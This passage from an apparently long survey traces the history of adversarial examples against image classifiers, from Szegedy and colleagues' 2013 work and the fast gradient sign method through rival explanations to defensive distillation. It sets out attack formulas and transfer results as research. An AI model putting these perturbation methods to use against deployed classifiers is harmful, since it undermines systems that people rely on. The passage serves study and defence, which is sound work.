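The loss is the quantity that training normally reduces. It is small when the network gives label l a high probability, and it varies smoothly with the pixels, so it has a gradient. The number c sets the penalty for altering the image. If c is very large, the image stays the same and so does its label, while a very small c changes the label but alters the image more than necessary. Trying different values of c leads to the smallest alteration that still produces label l.

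For each value of c they solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, in a version that keeps every variable within fixed limits. L-BFGS follows the gradient, as in the attack on PDF detectors, but also uses gradients from earlier steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it take better steps. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, so the result is only an approximation, and even smaller changes may exist. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss had a single valley.

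### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues measured each change by its root mean square,

√(Σᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n)

where x′ is the altered image and n the number of pixel values. A result of 0.1 means that a typical pixel moved by a tenth of the range from black to white.

"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" reports an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images on AlexNet, which is less than two grey levels per pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The network labelled all the altered photographs shown in the paper as ostriches, including one of a school bus, and the paper stresses that the images were picked at random. The method also worked on a network of about a billion weights that other researchers had trained, without labels, on 10 million images from YouTube. A simple classifier on top of that network decided whether a picture showed a car, and tiny changes to pictures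 of cars made it miss them.

Most of their measurements come from much smaller networks, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Fooling these networks took changes of about 0.06, or 15 grey levels, per pixel, roughly ten times as much as for the photographs. Biggio and colleagues had already turned a 3 into a 7 using the same dataset. The near-invisible changes that made the discovery famous are thus mainly a feature of larger images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the follow-up that attributed the errors to the networks' nearly linear behaviour, likewise describes the changes as indistinguishable to the eye only "on some datasets", with ImageNet as its example.

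Linear classifiers had the same weakness as deep networks. When Szegedy and colleagues tested them on the digits, the most accurate one needed an average change of 0.062 to be fooled, about as much as a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output). A very strong penalty on large weights raised this to 0.14, but the classifier then misread a fifth of ordinary test digits. Keeping the weights small had been the standard remedy for spam filters, with the same drawback. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* criticizes how often people nonetheless took the results to show a flaw specific to deep networks.

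### Examples that fool other networks

If each adversarial example exploited an accident of one network's training, a second network should classify it correctly. Szegedy and colleagues altered training digits until one classifier got all of them wrong, then ran the other classifiers on them. The table gives some of the error rates. "100-unit" and "200-unit" are networks with two hidden layers of that size. The autoencoder is a network first trained, without labels, to compress and reconstruct digits.

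| Images altered to fool | Average change | Linear classifier | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear classifier with very strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
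| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| None (random noise) | 0.3 | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

The rows for noise show that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Images altered to fool the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network four times as often as random noise nearly five times as strong. In another comparison, a network still classified 51% of the digits correctly after so much noise was added that a person could hardly read them.

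But transfer was uneven. Szegedy and colleagues write that "a relatively large fraction" of the examples fooled other networks, which overstates some of these results. Examples made for the 100-unit network fooled the autoencoder only 2% of the time, and the high rates in the second row come from changes more than twice as large as most of the others. The linear classifier also misclassifies about 7% of the unaltered training digits, so some of the errors in its column are not due to transfer.

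Szegedy and colleagues then varied the training data by splitting the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second, and altered test digits to fool each in turn. Between the two networks trained on the same half, digits altered to fool one also fooled the other in 26.2% of cases in one direction and 6.25% in the other. Between networks with no training images in common, the rates were 5.1% to 8.2%. Random noise of the same strength caused error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%. Some of the altered digits' effect therefore transferred even between networks trained on different images, though the rates were low for an attacker's purposes. All of these experiments used small networks on MNIST, and the researchers published no transfer rates for AlexNet.

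### Pockets in the space of images

These results are hard to reconcile with the networks' accuracy. If a network misclassifies fewer than 2% of new digits, we would not expect every digit to have a nearly identical version that the network misclassifies.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets", regions so improbable that ordinary images practically never fall into them, yet so numerous that one lies close to almost any image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which can be found between any two points on a line, even though a point picked at random is almost certainly irrational. A test set is in effect a random sample, so it would practically never reveal the pockets, but an optimisation method that searches for them would find one near almost any image.

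The evidence is consistent with this picture but does not prove it. Random noise rarely changed the label, so errors are rare in random directions, and the search found an error close to every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. Neither finding shows that the regions are small. One large region on the far side of a flat boundary would give the same results, as long as random noise seldom points straight at the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

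Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, later listed as a myth the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. He argued that most arbitrary points in the space of images are misclassified, and one network classified about 70% of random noise samples as horses with high confidence. This is a good argument that errors are not rare in the space as a whole, but a weaker one about the area around a real photograph, since pure noise is far from any photograph.

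Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a cause inside AlexNet. For each layer, they computed an upper limit on how much it can magnify a change in its input. These limits multiply, so eight layers that can each double a change could together magnify it 2⁸ = 256 times. The researchers found that magnification was possible from the first layer on, and proposed penalising high limits during training. Low limits would guarantee that small changes have small effects, but high limits prove little, because changes to actual images may never be magnified that much. The Carnegie Mellon notes called this explanation "not very persuasive" because a limit that holds for all possible inputs doesn't describe what happens near a particular one.

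The idea of pockets did suggest a remedy, which was to train networks on examples from inside them. Designers already trained networks on shifted or otherwise distorted copies of their images, but such distortions are all of a few similar kinds and would seldom land in a pocket. Szegedy and colleagues instead kept a pool of adversarial examples, constantly replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed them into the training data. A 100-unit network trained this way misread fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% when trained with only a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they made adversarial examples for the outputs of the hidden layers as well as for the pixels.

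This was adversarial training, which Lowd and Meek had tried on spam filters eight years earlier. The figures show that the network got better at reading ordinary digits, but they don't measure whether it became harder to fool. The training may only have moved the adversarial examples elsewhere, a possibility raised in the Carnegie Mellon notes. The method was also too slow for general use because it had to solve a full optimisation problem for every example it added.

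### Who was first

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper online on 21 December 2013 and presented it at a conference in 2014, which is why many later authors date the start of adversarial machine learning to 2014. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about the field. They cite the spam-filter attacks of 2004 and 2005, the taxonomy of 2006 and their own gradient attack on PDF detectors as earlier work. They also point to a 2007 workshop on learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading conference on neural networks and machine learning, and to an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017.

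They also go back further, to 2002, when Matsumoto and colleagues deceived fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints made from plastic-like materials. This example fits less well than the spam filters because a fake fingerprint copies a real one, so the system may well be right about the pattern and wrong only about whose finger is on the sensor. Nobody had to search for an input that the classifier misreads. Wagner and Soto's disguised break-ins, from the same year, seem a better early example.

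The two sides largely agree on the narrower question of who first used gradients to fool a neural network. Goodfellow describes the discoveries as concurrent and says that Biggio and colleagues published first, earlier in 2013. His earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012, so that work was probably under way before the PDF attack appeared. Biggio and Roli call the image paper a parallel discovery that started from different premises. The agreement is more convincing because both sides have a stake in the matter.

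Biggio and Roli claim that their 2013 attack was the first to demonstrate transfer, in which an example made to fool one model also fools another. The attacker trained a surrogate model of the same type as the target, but on different files. Szegedy and colleagues went further by showing that examples could transfer between a linear classifier and a neural network, or between networks of different sizes.

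"Intriguing properties of neural networks" made other contributions that were more clearly new. It showed that the weakness affected the best image-recognition networks of the day and could be exploited without visibly changing a photograph. A network that labels a school bus an ostrich after a change no person can see has evidently learned something other than what buses look like, which is harder to understand than a spam filter misclassifying an unusual message because it contains "campus". The paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow says that he coined it while helping to write the paper, and that this was probably his most important contribution.

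The two communities remained unaware of each other's work for a while. In November 2014 the Carnegie Mellon notes suggested that other kinds of classifier might be just as vulnerable and proposed trying the method on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had published that experiment more than a year earlier.

### The smallest change and the most confident error

The different starting points left a lasting difference in method. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how unstable a network is, so they measured how little it takes to change its answer. An attacker has no reason to be so economical. If he can alter an input by some amount without being noticed, or without breaking his malware, he may as well use all of it, as in the gradient attack on PDF detectors. Biggio and Roli extend that attack to classifiers with more than two labels. If the classifier gives each label l a score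 fₗ, and the input's true label is k, the attacker's task is to

maximise [highest fₗ(x′) among the wrong labels] − fₖ(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Here d(x, x′) is again the size of the change, and d_max is its limit. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label, such as one employee's face, uses that label's score instead of the highest score.

An example made with the smallest change that causes an error lies just across the decision boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly. Szegedy and colleagues' data show how much this matters. After measuring transfer between the networks trained on halves of MNIST, they enlarged the same changes from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1 without altering their direction.

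| | Change of about 0.06 | Change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different size, same training digits | 6.25–26.2% | 96–98% |
| Same size, different training digits | 5.9–8.2% | 27–43% |
| Different size and different training digits | 5.1–8.2% | 22–50% |
| Random noise | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The transfer rates were therefore low mostly because the attacks stopped at the boundary. Anyone who judged the danger of surrogate models from the first column would have badly underestimated it.

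The choice of attack can also make a defence look better than it is. Biggio and Roli describe an experiment on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 household objects such as cups and bottles of detergent. A deep network turned each picture into features, which a support vector machine then classified. As a defence, the system rejected any picture whose features lay far from those of all the training examples, much as Biggio and colleagues had proposed for PDF files. This worked against small changes to a picture but failed against larger ones, which made the features of a detergent bottle indistinguishable from those of a cup even though the picture still looked nothing like a cup. Testing with only the smallest sufficient change would not have revealed this failure.

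Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against the size of the permitted change, from zero upwards. Such a curve may show that the classifier that is more accurate on ordinary inputs fails sooner under attack. They accept the smallest change as a good measure of sensitivity, but object to the idea that an adversarial example has to be a minimal one.

Goodfellow had reached a similar position by 2018. He preferred to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a normal input and whether or not it succeeds. His example was a photograph of an apple inside a mesh bag, which a leading vision system labelled only "material". This definition also covers the spam and PDF files in the earlier cases.

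### Thirteen thousand papers

Similar work soon followed the image paper. Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper is discussed in the Carnegie Mellon notes, took up the opposite question of how unrecognisable an image can be while a network still labels it with high confidence. They used an evolutionary search to produce patterns that meant nothing to people but that networks identified as familiar objects with at least 99.6% confidence.

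Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), a guide for newcomers last updated in November 2019, put the number at over 1,000. The list stopped updating in September 2025, and Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation, gives its final length as 13,697 entries. Carlini described the list as unfiltered, so its length measures research activity rather than progress. His guide's reading list begins with the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues.

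Both lines of work have since received honours, though not for their competing discoveries. In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its Test of Time Award, which honours a paper from ten years earlier, to the paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on poisoning support vector machines. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning. An honourable mention went to the paper that had introduced the YouTube network, which Szegedy and colleagues had caused to miss cars.

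Two years later, in 2024, ICLR gave its first award of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues had presented their work at that conference, and their paper was the runner-up, behind one on a method for generating data. The chairs wrote that the runner-up had "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks" and of defences against them. Each conference considers only papers from its own past meetings, so neither award shows who made the discovery first. The gradient attack on PDF detectors was presented at a third conference and was not eligible for either award.

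Researchers who work on neural networks still tend to date the discovery to 2013. The mathematical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with having "first empirically observed" the phenomenon. That is defensible if the phenomenon is a change too small to see, but wrong if it is the deliberate deception of a classifier. Biggio was still correcting the date in an October 2025 lecture, where he showed a slide stating that the security of machine learning "did not start in 2014!" Yet he, too, used 2014 to divide the lecture into a decade before adversarial examples and a decade after.

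## Why small changes work: the linear explanation of 2014 and its rivals

Szegedy and colleagues had found a misclassified neighbour for every image they tried, but they could only guess why. In December 2014 two of them, Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy, proposed an answer with their Google colleague Jonathon Shlens in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

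### Small changes that add up

Take a linear classifier that multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker who may change every pixel by at most ε, and wants to raise the score as far as possible, should add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. The score then becomes

w·x + ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| = w·x + εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. No pixel has changed by more than ε, but the score moves further the more pixels there are.

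Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker changes each value by ε = 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. With 100 inputs (a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels), the attacker can shift the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1. With 100,000 inputs, roughly a colour photograph of 180 by 180 pixels, the same change to each value shifts the score by 100. If each image's score starts 5 points on the correct side of the threshold, the attack fails on the small image and succeeds on the large one.

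Random noise of the same strength does very little, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of n, so for the large image it is 0.01 × 0.1 × √100,000, or about 0.3. This fits the earlier finding that networks tolerate strong noise but fail under much weaker changes in the right direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close to linear. Many networks consist of units that output zero when the weighted sum of their inputs is negative and the sum itself when it is positive, so each unit is linear on either side of zero. Designers choose such units because their near-linearity makes networks easy to train. If the argument is right, it also makes them easy to fool.

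### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker can treat its gradient as a list of weights. Let J(x, y) be the loss for an image x with the correct label y, and let g be the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change η,

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

No ηᵢ may be larger than ε in size, so each term of the sum is greatest when ηᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ. The most damaging change is therefore

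η = ε sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient per image, whereas the earlier search solved an optimisation problem for each one. The method finds the worst possible change exactly for a linear classifier with two labels, but for a network it works only to the extent that the gradient stays roughly the same over the distance ε.

Their best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixel values by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

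They also attacked whole test sets, using MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Misclassified | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax regression) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
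| Radial network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a deep network built from linear pieces. The radial network scores an image by its distance from stored points, much like the radial kernel in the PDF detectors.

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by noting that MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The radial network supports their explanation best. It made many mistakes, but its confidence in them was close to zero, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits, so a user could have discarded its wrong answers. However, Goodfellow and colleagues could not build a deep version that both resisted attack and learned its training data well.

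### Adversarial training at every step

The new method was cheap enough to use throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε sign(g), y)

and recomputed g as training went on, so that the adversarial examples always targeted the network's current weights. For a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1, the loss on the altered examples works out as

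log(1 + exp(ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| − y(w·x + b)))

The term ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| has the same role as the s that Globerson and Roweis added to the training error of their spam filter in 2006. Each is the most an opponent could subtract from the evidence for the correct answer.

The maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Examples made for the undefended network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, so an attacker gained little by transferring them. As a control, the researchers trained networks on digits with random noise of the same strength, and those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples. This result follows from the linear argument, because random noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction.

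Much of the researchers' interest was in accuracy on unaltered images. With adversarial training, a larger network misread an average of 0.782% of unaltered test digits, compared with 1.14% without it. They called this the best result reported for networks that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

The 17.9% figure calls for caution because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. PDFrate's retraining had failed against a different attack, and later versions of adversarial training used stronger attacks that took many small steps.

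### Broad regions instead of pockets

The 2013 paper had suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, spread as densely as the rational numbers. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) described a classifier of this kind, which labels a number "positive" if it is either positive and irrational or negative and rational. Tested on random numbers, it would almost never be wrong, yet there would be misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Such a classifier is possible, but nobody had explained why training would produce one.

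Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by moving an image of a 4 steadily in the direction their method had found. The network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and its wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of distances (ε). If the errors lay in small pockets, right and wrong answers would have alternated rapidly. They showed this for only one digit and one direction, but the result is direct evidence of a broad region of errors.

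Broad regions also help explain transfer, because a second network with a slightly different boundary will probably misclassify much of the same region. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that all networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier for that task. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The radial network matched the maxout network in only 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow's team concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer, though not the only one.

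### Confident labels for meaningless images

Also in December 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which described meaningless patterns that networks took for familiar objects. They called these patterns fooling images.

Their evolutionary search altered pictures at random and kept the ones that raised the network's confidence in any label. One version changed pixels independently and produced images that looked like television static. Another evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, producing stripes, symmetries and repeated shapes. Within 50 generations, both versions produced images that a digit classifier mistook for digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.59%,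 although 45 labels reached 99%. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

Some of these patterns made sense once a person knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange on blue. A network that only has to tell classes apart needs just the features that distinguish a baseball from the other 999 categories, and a pattern can have those features without looking like a ball.

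Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier gives each class a region far larger than the area its training images occupy, so a picture can be deep inside the "baseball" region but far from any photograph of a baseball. This matches the linear explanation, because a linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues found that small images did not have to be evolved to fool a network. Their maxout network classified 98.35% of plain noise samples as digits, with an average confidence of 92.8%, while the radial network was never fooled.

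Training on fooling images had mixed success. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for them and retrained the digit classifier repeatedly, but after 15 rounds the search still found new ones. The same method cut AlexNet's median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, drawn by the same kind of formula, into the new class. It had evidently learned the generator's style, which wouldn't help against an attacker who used a different generator.

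### A boundary that runs too close to the data

Tanay and Griffin rejected both the linear explanation and the pocket explanation. They objected that the 100,000-input example holds the original score fixed while the number of inputs grows. If more pixels mean more evidence, the score grows too. If the score had risen from 5 to 5,000 as the number of inputs increased a thousandfold, the attacker would need an ε of 0.5 for both images.

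To test this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Fooling either one on 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having fifty times as many pixels didn't make the attack easier. The number of pixels alone therefore doesn't determine how easily a classifier can be fooled. But enlarging a digit adds hardly any information, because each new pixel mostly repeats its neighbours. In photographs, where the evidence from different pixels may partly cancel, the classifier's score could grow more slowly with the number of pixels than the shift an attacker can cause.

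They also constructed a task in which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half equally. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the right half grey, which would leave a person unsure too. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

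Their own explanation concerns the angle of the boundary. Suppose that images have two features, the first +1 or −1 depending on the class and the second always 0. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ both classify every image correctly. With the first score, an attacker must move an image a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. With the second, an attacker can move an image with x₁ = 1 to the boundary by changing x₂ by only −0.01, because 1 + 100 × (−0.01) = 0. The second boundary runs almost parallel to the line on which the data lie, so every image is close to it.

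Real images vary in all directions, but in some only slightly. Tanay and Griffin calculated that if the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another, tilting the classifier's boundary from 9 to 81 degrees can change as few as 0.2% of the labels. That would barely change the classifier's score on an ordinary test.

They distinguished two reasons for a tilt. The tilt may improve accuracy, in which case an accurate classifier has to be somewhat vulnerable. Or the classifier may have overfitted in directions where images hardly vary. They blamed overfitting for the strongest adversarial examples and recommended penalizing large weights more heavily. Their analysis and experiments dealt with linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

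### Errors are never far away in many dimensions

In 2018, Gilmer, Metz and five colleagues, including Goodfellow himself, proposed another explanation in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They asked whether a classifier must have a particular flaw to have adversarial examples, or whether a very small number of ordinary errors is enough.

"Adversarial Spheres" describes a classification task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere it is on. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from where it started, while the closest two of 10,000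 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They then proved that on the inner sphere the average distance d to the nearest error is limited by the error rate μ, whatever the classifier. The limit is approximately

d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in 10 million raises it only to about 0.23. The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if a classifier confines its errors to a single cap around one pole, a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, and so almost to everything else.

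Three kinds of network came close to this limit, so on the spheres they could be made more robust only by reducing their errors. Real images of handwritten digits, from the MNIST dataset, gave a different result. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on them with an error rate of 0.7%, and its nearest errors lay at an average distance of 1.3. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. Geometry therefore does not rule out digit classifiers far more robust than the one they trained.

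*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applied similar reasoning to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a class takes up enough of the space, nearly all its members lie close to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. The amount of space that photographs of one class take up is harder to establish. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues object that geometric limits cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections.

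### Fragile patterns that predict the label

The explanations so far treat adversarial examples as mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues at MIT proposed instead that the network is responding to patterns that do indicate the wrong label, though people cannot see them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

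average of y·f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average of [smallest y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it stops being reliable when someone alters the input. The number of fonts in a PDF, for example, indicates malware fairly reliably until someone inserts a page of text. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize the use of such features.

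Their main experiment tested whether these invisible patterns carry real information:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For every training image they picked a new label and altered the image very slightly, so that the network gave it that label.
3. They recorded the new label as the correct one. To a person, the collection now looked mislabelled, with photographs of dogs marked "cat".
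4. They trained a second network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

In one version they picked the new labels at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that, for example, relabeled every dog as a cat. The table gives the second network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a set of ImageNet animals sorted into nine groups.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
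|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that had learned what dogs look like would label ordinary dogs "cat" and do worse than guessing. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

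This counts against overfitting as the main cause, since chance patterns in one training set would not help a network classify new photographs. It also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs will find similar patterns. In a test with five types of network, those that learned more from the mislabelled images were also easier to fool with examples made for the original network.

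Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as on how networks compute.

Their mathematical model is closer to Tanay and Griffin's account than the disagreement over overfitting suggests. Suppose that feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and that feature B averages ±0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Classifying by A alone is right 84% of the time, and by B alone 98%. If the two vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 400 for B. An attacker can then flip the classification of a typical input by changing B by 0.0125. The large weight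 on B tilts the boundary steeply, but it also makes the classifier accurate.

The linear explanation also survives in part, although Ilyas and colleagues object that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Their own account explains which patterns an attacker alters, but the sum of many small shifts may still explain how the attacker can alter them without visibly changing the picture.

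### Bugs as well as features

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced the replies that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not become a good classifier, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

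Gabriel Goh examined whether some visible evidence had leaked into the mislabelled images. He found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It can't explain the results with the fixed rule, where the visible evidence points to the wrong answer. Another reply argued that the theory was a special case of models' well-known reliance on superficial correlations that fail when conditions change.

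In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues thanked the critics for helping them refine their understanding. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, even the initial sceptics replicated and largely extended the findings. That is a fair description of the experiments, but Nakkiran's result still limits how much they explain.

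Recent work supports both sides of this compromise. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical images, where classifiers that rely on patterns doctors cannot see are a practical concern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

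### Features that share the same space

A newer explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of image networks that derive scores for 1,000 labels from 512 numbers. The directions representing different features must then overlap, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others.

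Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, so one active feature disturbs the reading of another by about 4% of the first feature's strength, which hardly matters. But if an attacker activates 50 features whose overlaps all have the same sign, the disturbances add up to twice the strength of a fully active feature. Natural images rarely produce such combinations, because they activate only a few features at a time. As in the linear explanation, many small effects add up, but they come from internal features instead of pixels.

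This account conflicts with the theory of useful patterns, because it doesn't require the altered features to have anything to do with the wrong label. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two. He argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space and so reduces their overlap. He found that, on average, the abandoned features had interfered with others more than the ones the network kept. The causal evidence is still thin. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* claims only that superposition is at least one cause, and notes that no explanation is widely accepted.

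### Questions still open

The experiments show that several causes exist, but not how much each contributes. The accuracy of networks trained on mislabelled images proves that the alterations contain useful patterns, but not what share of a network's adversarial examples depend on them. It is also unclear how much those patterns reflect the world and how much they reflect the way networks learn. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites work from 2023 arguing that non-robust features are useful only to networks trained on labelled examples. It also reports that such features mislead standard networks on some unaltered photographs, on which robust networks do better.

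Researchers also haven't settled whether a robust classifier must be less accurate. In the example with features A and B, accuracy falls from almost 99% to 84% when a classifier stops using the fragile feature. But Ilyas and colleagues describe other data on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and only adversarial training finds it. Nobody knows which case photographs resemble more.

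## Defensive distillation, 2015–2017: a defence broken twice

Designers wanted to protect image networks from attack, but adversarial training was slow because it required fresh attacks throughout training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that needed no adversarial examples. In their tests, it cut an attack's success rate from over 95% to under 0.5%. Within a year and a half, two attacks had defeated it, one of which four of the defence's five designers had helped develop.

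### Training on softened probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way to compress a large network into one small enough for a phone. The small network learns from the large one's output probabilities instead of the original labels. For example, the large network might give a badly written 7 a probability of 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". The small network then learns that this digit resembles a 1, which it could not learn from the label alone.

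The last layer of such a network turns a list of scores z, called logits, into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. With two labels and logits of 4 and 2, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 52% and 48% at T = 20.

Defensive distillation keeps the second network the same size as the first:

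1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the second network's temperature back to 1 and put it to use.

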